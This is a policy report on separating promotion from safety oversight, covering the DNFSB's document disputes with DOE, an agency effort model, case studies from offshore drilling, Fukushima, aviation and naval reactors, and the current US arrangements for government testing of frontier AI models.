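| Nevada | Meetings and schedules for plutonium experiments | Schedules went beyond the Board's mission |
| Y-12, Tennessee | Weekly highlights report | Deliberative or predecisional |
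| Pantex, Texas | Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules | For internal use only |
| Pantex, Texas | Documents on electrical testers | Checking whether the Board had jurisdiction |

Most of this was routine material that the Board's staff had been receiving for years. In Nevada, NNSA stopped sending the managers' reports in January without telling the staff. When the staff asked again in March, NNSA sent copies with parts blacked out. The staff met the Nevada office's lawyer in April to discuss the "recent trend", according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026).

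A refusal to cooperate can interrupt the Board's safety work, as happened with the electrical testers at Pantex. Workers use them on warheads that they are assembling, taking apart or refurbishing, and a stray electrical current in a nuclear explosive could be extremely dangerous. The Board's staff had asked for 33 documents and held two rounds of meetings about the testers before NNSA paused its help on 11 March. By July, NNSA had not said whether it would resume.

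DOE has at least an arguable legal case for blacking out paragraphs about non-nuclear buildings, because the Board has no authority over them, although somebody at DOE then decides which paragraphs matter for safety. On weapons, the memo relies on a sentence in the statute that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions. But the next sentence gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs for its work, which has long included the safety of warhead assembly at Pantex. DOE's case is weakest on draft rules, because DOE made the same argument in 2018 and Congress amended the law to reject it.

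Access to drafts also matters most in practice. An adviser who first sees a rule after it takes effect can still criticise it, but by then the department has committed itself and contractors have begun to rely on it. On PULSE, the Board lost its chance to influence the decision simply because NNSA didn't reply in time.

The Board asked DOE to answer its concerns by 30 May, but Secretary Chris Wright had not replied by 10 July. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reported that the Board stopped posting its weekly and monthly site reports later that month while it worked with DOE on a review of sensitive information. Klotz had asked for much the same thing in 2017. The pause came when the Board had few ways left to influence DOE other than publicity, though some reports were reaching journalists again by October.

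In September a bipartisan committee of the New Mexico legislature voted unanimously to send letters to Wright and President Trump calling the obstruction of the Board and the loosening of safety rules an "urgent threat", according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

### Project Velocity

These rules are the directives that DOE writes into its contracts. On 13 August 2026 DOE announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and cancelled four others. They cover the national laboratories, the weapons plants and site operations in general.

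DOE argues that the old directives told contractors in too much detail how to do their work. It wants to move from checking that a contractor followed each procedure to holding the contractor responsible for results, which it calls performance-based accountability. The department said it had worked with laboratory leaders and other experts to remove outdated and duplicate requirements, and that the changes would not compromise safety or security. *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department also said the reforms followed more than thirty years of advice from GAO, Congress, the National Academies and others. The argument has some merit, because a contractor that spends its time proving it followed a redundant procedure has less time to look for real hazards.

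Judging nuclear safety by results is difficult because the worst accidents are very rare, so a dangerous plant can appear safe for years, as Savannah River did in the 1980s. Performance-based accountability can still work if DOE tracks small faults and near misses that may indicate a larger problem. But Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur say Project Velocity removes standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. If so, DOE is collecting less information about results even as it relies on them more.

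An earlier change shows how quickly that information can disappear. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, DOE narrowed the range of incidents that laboratories had to report to a national database. Los Alamos had reported 103 incidents in 2016 and 77 in the first nine months of 2017, between eight and nine a month in both periods. After the change took effect that autumn, the laboratory reported about four a month, probably because fewer kinds of incident had to be reported rather than because it had become twice as safe.

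Murray and Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that set DOE's budget, wrote to the department's acting inspector general on 20 November 2026 to ask for an investigation. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they put four groups of questions:

1. Whom did DOE consult, and did contractors propose or draft any of the new wording?
2. What safety analysis did DOE do beforehand, and was saving money the main reason for the changes?
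3. How far do the changes weaken DOE's ability to oversee its contractors?
4. Will DOE still notice cost overruns, delays and workers' exposure to hazards early enough to act?

They asked for a briefing within 30 days on how the inspector general would approach the review. Order 140.1, which contractors helped write, is an obvious precedent for the first question. The second question may be the most important, because a written analysis would let outsiders check DOE's assurance that safety has not suffered.

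Meanwhile, as of July 2026, DOE had still not issued Order 421.1, the new directive the Board most wanted. DOE had promised the order in response to the Board's 2020 recommendation, and it was meant to replace ambiguous nuclear safety requirements with clear ones. It was due in December 2024. In May 2025, DOE said it could not give a new date until it understood the effects of changes within the department.

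### The push for new plutonium

Meanwhile, DOE is trying to make plutonium pits for warheads much faster, as part of a thirty-year, $1.5 trillion program to renew the nuclear arsenal. The Board's concerns about working conditions at Los Alamos contributed to a three-year halt in pit production there in the 2010s, according to Scientific American.

In August 2025 DOE's deputy secretary ordered a 120-day study of pit production. Eight days later the acting head of NNSA set up a team to speed up production. Its assignment included reducing the safety analysis that facilities must complete, simplifying waste policy and re-examining the controls that prevent an accidental chain reaction. The Board asked for the team's draft plan and the finished study, but DOE had provided neither by July 2026.

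The Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for arms reductions, argues that DOE is weakening oversight to increase production. The team's assignment is good evidence of this for pits, because NNSA listed safety requirements among the things to cut. The evidence is weaker for Project Velocity, because its directives also apply to laboratories that make no weapons and the administration has been cutting rules in many places, including at the NRC. DOE could have wanted fewer rules even without a pit program, but the program makes it harder for DOE to listen to anyone who asks it to slow down.

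### What is known about safety

In October 2025, GAO officials said they had seen no evidence that safety had eroded since the Board lost its quorum. Allison Bawden, a GAO director, called it "a rational concern" that safety could erode if the Board also lost the power to make recommendations. The Board lost that power three months later, and most of the refusals came after that, so GAO's assessment is out of date.

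Several incidents have occurred since. On 15 June 2026, a fire broke out at Los Alamos in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling plutonium, while workers were testing non-nuclear material in a furnace. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) reported that the Board's inspectors were concerned that most gloveboxes in the building have no automatic fire suppression. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026) reported two near misses at the New Mexico waste repository that month.

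At Savannah River National Laboratory, staff found in March that someone had removed ceiling tiles in a workshop and disabled its fire suppression system (DNFSB's *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026)). SRS Watch, which strongly supports the Board, reported a fire with a release of radioactive material at the same laboratory on 28 October.

None of these incidents can be blamed on the missing members or the refused documents. Los Alamos had similar preventable incidents in earlier years, when the Board had a quorum and good access. The laboratory's own staff found the problem with the ceiling tiles and acted on it at once. These cases show that the Board's inspectors still get into the plants and report what they find.

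An increase in accidents would also be hard to detect. DOE has changed what its contractors must report, so counts from before and after the change are not comparable, and the most serious hazards may give no warning for years. DOE's own oversight has also decreased. In October 2026, GAO found that staff cuts at NNSA had reduced its oversight of nuclear material security (Newhouse 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). That finding concerns theft more than accidents, but the Board had asked DOE in July 2025 for regular briefings on how it would keep its safety oversight adequate as its workforce changed, and a year later DOE had not held any.

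## Is separation itself what makes hazardous programs safer?

Separation helps, but it isn't enough by itself, and at least one program, the US Navy's reactor program, has done very well without it. Separation helps most when promotion and safety compete for the same money and attention, and when the safety body has the staff, information and political support to act independently. Japan's experience since the Fukushima accident supports this fairly well, while offshore drilling and aviation support it less strongly.

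### A model of an agency with two tasks

An agency can neglect safety even if everyone in it is honest and works hard. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which studies an employer who gives a worker several tasks but can measure only some of the results. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their students' test scores spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure badly. Promotion and safety differ in much the same way, because an agency can count the reactors or warheads it finishes but not the accidents that good inspections prevented.

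A simplified version of their model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agency divides its effort between promotion, p, and safety, s, and chooses the amounts that maximise

ap + bs − p²/2 − s²/2 − kps

Here a is what the agency gains from each unit of promotion, in budget, praise or careers, and b is what it gains from each unit of safety work. The squared terms represent the effort each task takes, with each extra unit harder than the one before. The last term represents the conflict between the two tasks. When k is above zero, promotion makes safety work harder, perhaps because both need the same engineers or because an inspection stops production.

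The agency keeps adding effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. That happens when a = p + ks and b = s + kp. Solving the two equations together gives

s = (b − ka)/(1 − k²)

With a = 1, b = 0.6 and k = 0.5, the agency supplies 0.13 units of safety effort and 0.93 units of promotion effort. It gains 60 percent as much from a unit of safety effort as from a unit of promotion effort, but it supplies only one-seventh as much. If b fell to 0.5, it would supply no safety effort.

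A separate safety agency does no promotion, so the conflict term disappears, as if k were zero. The agency works until s equals b and supplies 0.6 units, more than four times as much as the combined agency. But if Congress then cuts its budget and ignores its reports, so that b falls to 0.1, it supplies only 0.1 units, less than the combined agency did.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a combined agency with b at 0.1 would supply nothing. Splitting backfires only if the split itself lowers b. That could happen if a small agency that only finds fault has less support in Congress than a large one that also builds things.

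| Arrangement | a | b | k | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined agency | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Combined, with less pressure to promote | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Combined, with more reward for safety | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Separate safety agency | none | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Separate but starved | none | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Combined, with tasks that help each other | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.47 |

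Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can get more effort on a task either by rewarding it more or by rewarding the competing task less. Congress could therefore have improved safety at the AEC somewhat by easing its demands for new reactors. In the last row, k is negative, meaning that each task makes the other easier. Splitting the agency would then reduce safety effort from 1.47 to 0.6.

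Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which is close to an argument for a separate regulator. But they warned that some tasks, such as producing goods and maintaining their quality, can't always be separated.

The model takes the rewards as fixed and assumes that effort leads directly to safety, but an overseer's work makes a plant safer only if the operator acts on it. The model also omits expertise, which a safety agency may lose when it is separated from the people who build the machines.

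### What studies of many agencies have found

Real agencies only partly fit the model. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) compared 144 US federal agencies using scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 programs between 2002 and 2008. Agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100 for meeting their goals, while the rest averaged 56.9. The gap was about as large after he controlled for the agencies' funding and politics.

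Regulatory programs in the mixed agencies averaged 49.0 and the other programs there averaged 48.2, so combining the two kinds of work seems to have hurt both about equally. If the model were the whole explanation, the regulatory programs should have done worse than the others. Employees of mixed agencies were less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but this accounted for only about 14 percent of the gap.

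These scores are at best a rough guide to safety. They measure whether a program met its own targets, and a program can set poor ones. Bush administration officials did the scoring and tended to rate conservative agencies higher. Only 11 of the 144 agencies were solely regulators.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that agencies with many programs struggle largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people. The AEC did both when it subsidised the Fermi reactor's builders and judged their application. An agency that helps one industry and regulates an unrelated one has much less reason to be lenient with either.

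In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), a study of agencies with several goals, the law professor Biber starts from the same economics but is more sceptical of splitting them. He expects agencies to neglect any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with an easily measured one, even if no industry has captured them. The US Forest Service, for example, was much better at selling timber than at finding out what logging did to wildlife.

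But he thinks the role of splitting is "likely quite limited", because many goals depend on each other. He writes that it would be silly to give logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land to separate agencies. Those agencies would need another one to settle their disputes, and that one would inherit the original conflict.

In many cases, Biber prefers to leave the work with the agency that already does it and have a second agency watch. The second agency may be able only to comment, or it may be able to block a decision, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can in effect do when a federal project threatens an endangered species. He expects blocking to work better than commenting but to cause more lawsuits and delay. The Board's members made much the same argument against NRC regulation in the 1990s.

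His reasoning suggests that civilian reactors were a good case for separating promotion from safety oversight. One group can design a reactor and another can review the utility's safety analysis. Separating the two is harder inside a weapons plant, where the crew that handles the plutonium must also keep the work safe, hour by hour.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). A month after the blowout Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, said the agency's three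 missions conflicted, and he began to break it up. By October 2011 leasing, safety and revenue each had a separate bureau.

MMS had been lenient. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that MMS had accepted a BP spill plan that didn't explain how to stop a deepwater blowout and listed walruses among the Gulf's animals. A consultant had also warned the agency that the device meant to seal a well in an emergency might fail in deep water, but MMS required no changes. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) argues that regulatory failures made the disaster possible.

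It is less clear that the agency's structure caused the leniency. Carrigan studied MMS in detail and found that its tax collectors had little to do with its inspectors. Most of the tax collectors worked near Denver, over a thousand miles from the Gulf, and had different skills and computer systems from the inspectors. Leasing and safety staff did share offices and work closely together, so a conflict between those two jobs was more plausible.

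But Congress was pushing hard for drilling by then. It had held more than twenty hearings mainly on offshore regulation in the agency's first 13 years, and one in the next 15. From 1996 to 2009, the leasing program's budget grew by almost $5 million more than the safety program's. In the model's terms, *a* was rising and *b* was falling. Congress would also have set the budget of a separate safety bureau.

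MMS was created in 1982 to fix problems caused by an earlier split. Until then, one bureau sold the leases and another supervised the drilling, and they duplicated some tasks, neglected others and fought over the rest.

American waters have had no spill comparable to Deepwater Horizon since 2010. That is weak evidence that the split made drilling safer, because such blowouts are very rare and Interior tightened its rules on well design and blowout preventers in the same period.

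On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that investigators traced the disaster mainly to the companies' mistakes, and that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems. It also says the merger will help the Trump administration's drive for "energy dominance". Burgum kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, which is an odd choice if Carrigan is right that revenue collection interfered least with safety.

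Several senior lawmakers asked for an investigation two days before the order (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated the old agency also warned that the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight.

The Department of the Interior promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" in *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. Less than a month after the order, it proposed relaxing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The first Trump administration had tried the same thing when the bureaus were still separate, so the merger can't be the reason. The new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was to leave in September for Halliburton, the oilfield services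 firm that cemented the Deepwater Horizon well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Until 2012 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's Cabinet Office watched the ministry from outside but could only advise, an arrangement a little like DOE and the Board.

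On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted. In 2008 engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant was protected against one of about 5.7 metres. The company built no higher defences, and it gave NISA the 2008 figure only four days before the disaster.

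A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It found that NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could knock out all power, yet had not made the company act. The inquiry blamed collusion between the regulators and the industry, but also a lack of expertise, which arose partly because officials moved in and out of NISA from other posts. A separate regulator with the same staff would have been freer to demand a seawall but might not have seen the need for one any sooner.

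In August 2011 the Japanese government planned to move nuclear safety oversight to the Environment Ministry, as Carrigan describes. Parliament went further the next year and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was attached to that ministry but led by five commissioners with fixed terms. In 2014 the authority absorbed a technical support body with several hundred specialists, which addressed the regulator's shortage of expertise more directly than the change of ministry had.

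The new regulator has been much stricter. It wrote tougher standards in 2013 and applied them to existing plants. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted. In November 2024 the regulator rejected a restart for the first time under the new standards, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor, Tsuruga 2.

This is probably the best case for separation outside the United States, though public opinion changed at the same time as the structure. After Fukushima, Japanese politicians had far more to lose from another accident, so even NISA would have faced pressure to be stricter. That pressure has since eased. In 2023 the government returned control of the limit on how long reactors may run to the economy ministry, over one commissioner's objection, and the ministry can now allow some to run beyond sixty years. The regulator still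 checks whether ageing reactors are safe.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and oversees airlines, and for decades it also had a legal duty to promote civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had been too protective of the fast-growing new airline. That October Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation and made safety its highest priority.

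Congress removed only part of the FAA's duty to promote aviation. Biber quotes the US Code of 2000, which still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". But the remaining wording probably had little influence on the FAA's worst failure since then, which came from how the agency divided the work of checking new aircraft.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of that checking, because it could never hire enough specialists to do it all. By late 2016 it had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed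 346 people.

The FAA had in practice put promotion and safety oversight back into one organisation by delegating checks of the design to Boeing employees. Those employees worked for a company that was racing to catch up with its European rival, Airbus. Removing promotion from the FAA's mandate could not change what Boeing stood to gain. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it.

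The same system has also produced a good safety record in everyday flying. No crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Delegation may be acceptable for familiar designs but dangerous for a new feature that only the manufacturer fully understands.

### The Navy's reactors

The strongest evidence against separation comes from Naval Reactors, the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. It designs the reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers, sets their safety rules, oversees crew training, and remains responsible for the reactors until disposal. The NRC does not license these reactors, and Congress excluded them from the Board's jurisdiction in 1988. The program reports more than 7,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

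The Navy's reactor safety record is impressive, but less conclusive than it looks. American civilian reactors have had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would still have had about a one-in-five chance of avoiding a meltdown so far. Its reactors are also much smaller than most civilian ones, and much of the evidence about them is secret.

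The program's definition of a reactor accident is also narrow. When the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, its reactor had probably shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. The program later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

Even so, Naval Reactors has done far better than the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons plants, which also combined production and safety. Several features probably explain this:

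- *Long tenure.* Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program from its start in 1949 until 1982, and his successors serve eight-year terms. A director who skips a test to save time may well still be in charge when the part fails.
- *Technical control.* The directors are nuclear engineers or experienced nuclear officers, and the program has laboratories that work only for it. DOE relied on its contractors to tell it what was safe.
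- *Selection and testing.* The director personally interviews officers who want to join, and examiners from outside the ship regularly test each crew on its reactor.
- *Direct reporting.* The program keeps its own representatives in shipyards and laboratories, who report to headquarters and not to the local managers.
- *A mission that depends on safety.* The crew lives beside the reactor for months, and a single bad accident could close foreign ports to the whole nuclear fleet.

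The last feature makes k negative in the model, at least in part. A safer reactor is also more useful to the Navy. A manager at a plutonium plant in the 1950s, by contrast, could release waste into the air or ground for years and still meet every production target.

Naval Reactors also has more internal separation than its reputation suggests. Fleet commanders want ships at sea, but they don't write the reactor rules and can't waive them. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 admired this arrangement. It recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements to engineers independent of the shuttle program's budget and schedule. Naval Reactors has also sent new designs to the NRC for comment, although it didn't need the NRC's permission to build them.

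Other military programs show that putting everything under one command isn't enough to prevent accidents. The Soviet navy's reactors had no outside civilian regulator either, and several had fatal accidents, including an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people. In the United States, a small reactor built for the Army exploded in Idaho in 1961 and killed its three operators.

Others have copied parts of the program with some success. The nuclear industry chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the Navy's first nuclear submarine, to lead INPO, which adopted similar habits of close inspection and training. James Watkins brought the same background to DOE in 1989, but he inherited dozens of ageing plants of different designs, run by contractors, and he left after four years. A government could copy the long terms, examinations and direct reporting fairly easily, but it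 would be much harder to recreate a single customer that wants a small number of similar machines, pays what they cost, and suffers immediately if they fail.

### What splitting costs

The most obvious loss from separation is expertise, as the AEC's defenders warned. A separate agency can hire its own specialists and run its own experiments, as the NRC and the new Japanese regulator have done, but it competes with the promoter and the industry for a small number of people. If it can't pay them, it may rely on the industry's experts, as the FAA does.

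Splitting an agency also makes it harder to coordinate related work. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two when the tasks behind those missions depend on each other. Carrigan adds that confused priorities do the most damage in roughly the same circumstances in which coordination is most valuable, so the agencies that people most want to break up may also lose the most from being split.

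Even within a single agency, MMS, safety staff sometimes failed to send revised production figures to the auditors who needed them to check royalties. Two agencies with separate heads would have even less reason to share such information unless the law required it.

An overseer outside the plant also depends on others for information. The operator knows first when a pump is failing or a calculation has changed, and a separate agency may find out late, as NISA did with the tsunami estimate, or not at all. The Board has been weakened when the department it oversees withheld documents and when presidents left its seats empty. An agency in that position may be fully independent and still be close to the starved case in the model.

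*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, finds trade-offs in every design and warns that formal independence often differs from actual independence. Many of the scholars it cites consider an agency's own source of money more important than protection from dismissal, because whoever controls the budget can still control the agency. The review also finds that ordinary management, such as where staff sit and which professions they come from, can strengthen or undo the effect of a reorganisation.

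Separation also carries a danger, clear from the model, that an organisation rewarded only for promotion will do no safety work of its own and may come to regard safety as the overseer's job. No inspector can make up for that, because the operator makes hundreds of small decisions a day that no outsider sees. Both American nuclear arrangements guard against this in law. A utility remains responsible for the safety of the reactor it is licensed to run, and the Secretary of Energy remains responsible for the weapons plants whatever the Board advises.

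## How do governments' AI bodies combine promotion and safety now?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each keep their main AI safety body inside an organisation that also promotes the technology. The European body has had binding powers since August 2026. The other two can only test the models that companies choose to show them. The American body also lost two directors in 2026 and, by most accounts, much of its freedom to publish.

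### An evaluator inside the Commerce Department

At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute had no regulatory powers, so it relied on agreements with companies. It signed the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

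In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its tasks, most of which involve evaluation. CAISI was to test models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden flaws in foreign systems. But it was also to represent the United States abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The people who judge whether an American model is dangerous must therefore also argue against other countries' rules for it.

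Promotion was still prominent in March 2026, when CAISI's chief of staff presented its five focus areas. The first was to spread AI through the US economy, and the second was to encourage other countries to adopt American AI (NIST, 2026). The rest covered competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The order may mean little, and CAISI was doing a lot of testing at the time, but the list resembles the AEC's combination of promotion and safety work.

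### Access by agreement

The best argument for CAISI has been its access to developers' models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do, including what it would normally refuse to do. Specialists from other agencies take part in the evaluations. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026.

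This is better access than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has recently had to some DOE documents, even though a statute backs the Board. AI companies have reasons to grant it, because the government knows things about weapons that they don't, and a favourable result is worth more from an official tester than from their own staff. But a company that fell out with the government, or feared a bad result, could refuse to share its next model. The secretary also has a say in the terms. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect his directives and the administration's AI plan.

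### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director, then dropped him within days. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays an unofficial account from the Washington Post, which reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Nobody reported an objection to Burns's work at OpenAI, although the reasonable argument against letting someone test a recent employer's products would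 have applied there too.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run DOE's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director and still held the role at the start of November.

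The post has none of the protection that Congress gave the Board's members. It has no fixed term and requires no Senate vote, and the secretary can replace the director without giving a reason. The president can now probably dismiss an NRC commissioner too, but he would still have to do it in public and ask the Senate to confirm a successor.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the cyber risks of advanced AI. It followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure in three steps:

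1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose who those partners are.

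The last step is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licence or approval. An earlier draft had a 90-day window. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, reportedly opposed the order until the window was shortened.

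CAISI, which was already testing models for cyber risks, doesn't appear in the order. The three agencies only have to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the head of NIST.

Moving the work out of Commerce could have separated it from promotion, and the NSA has more expertise in hacking than NIST. But the NSA also has its own use for a model that can break into computers, and Mitchell cites a report that it was already using Mythos. CISA has less of a conflict, since its job is defence, but the administration had cut its staff by a third. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers have finished, or if they and the developer disagree. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer can apparently release the model anyway.

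### The halt to published evaluations

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

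Security can be a good reason to keep such results private. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, and the NRC doesn't publish the security weaknesses of power plants. But if the pause covered every report, as the Journal's sources said, security wouldn't explain it, because the reports could leave out the technical details.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to reverse the policy. His letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) relies mainly on a promotional argument. He wrote that CAISI's published work helps American researchers and companies, and that it had exposed security problems in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Promotion and openness can go together, but this argument for publishing works best for reports that embarrass a foreign competitor.

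Since the pause began, NIST's website has carried draft guidance from the unit on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027, and an item about a Chinese model released in August 2026 (NIST). This suggests the unit can still publish testing methods and write about Chinese models. But it seems to have stopped publishing findings about new American models, which matter most for safety oversight at home.

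### Commerce acts without CAISI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also showed that it could restrict an AI model quickly. On 12 June, ten days after the order, its export-control bureau told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its most capable model, and Anthropic took both down. The Brennan Center says the apparent reason was a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* adds that Amazon had taken safety concerns about Anthropic to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

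A department that promotes an industry can evidently still act against a company in it. It is harder to tell whether this action was safety oversight. Nobody had published a standard that the models failed, the classified tests didn't exist yet, and Anthropic was already quarrelling with the administration, though the administration's allies denied that the quarrel played a part. Under the AEC's licensing rules, a utility at least knew which agency would judge its plant and could ask a court to review the decision. An AI company in June 2026 faced a voluntary testing scheme and, separately, the possibility of an export order.

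### The new name and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The same day, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with these companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

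Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vance and Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton's task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. That makes the Force mainly a body for promotion, though Clayton, with his access to intelligence, could also bring a serious warning to the president quickly.

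### Who does CAISSI report to?

Officially CAISSI is still part of NIST, and its head answers to the Commerce Secretary. Unnamed officials describe something different.

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the story and attributes the plan to a White House official. It also cites a senior Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the unit. If so, the White House was already involved when CAISI was told to stop publishing.

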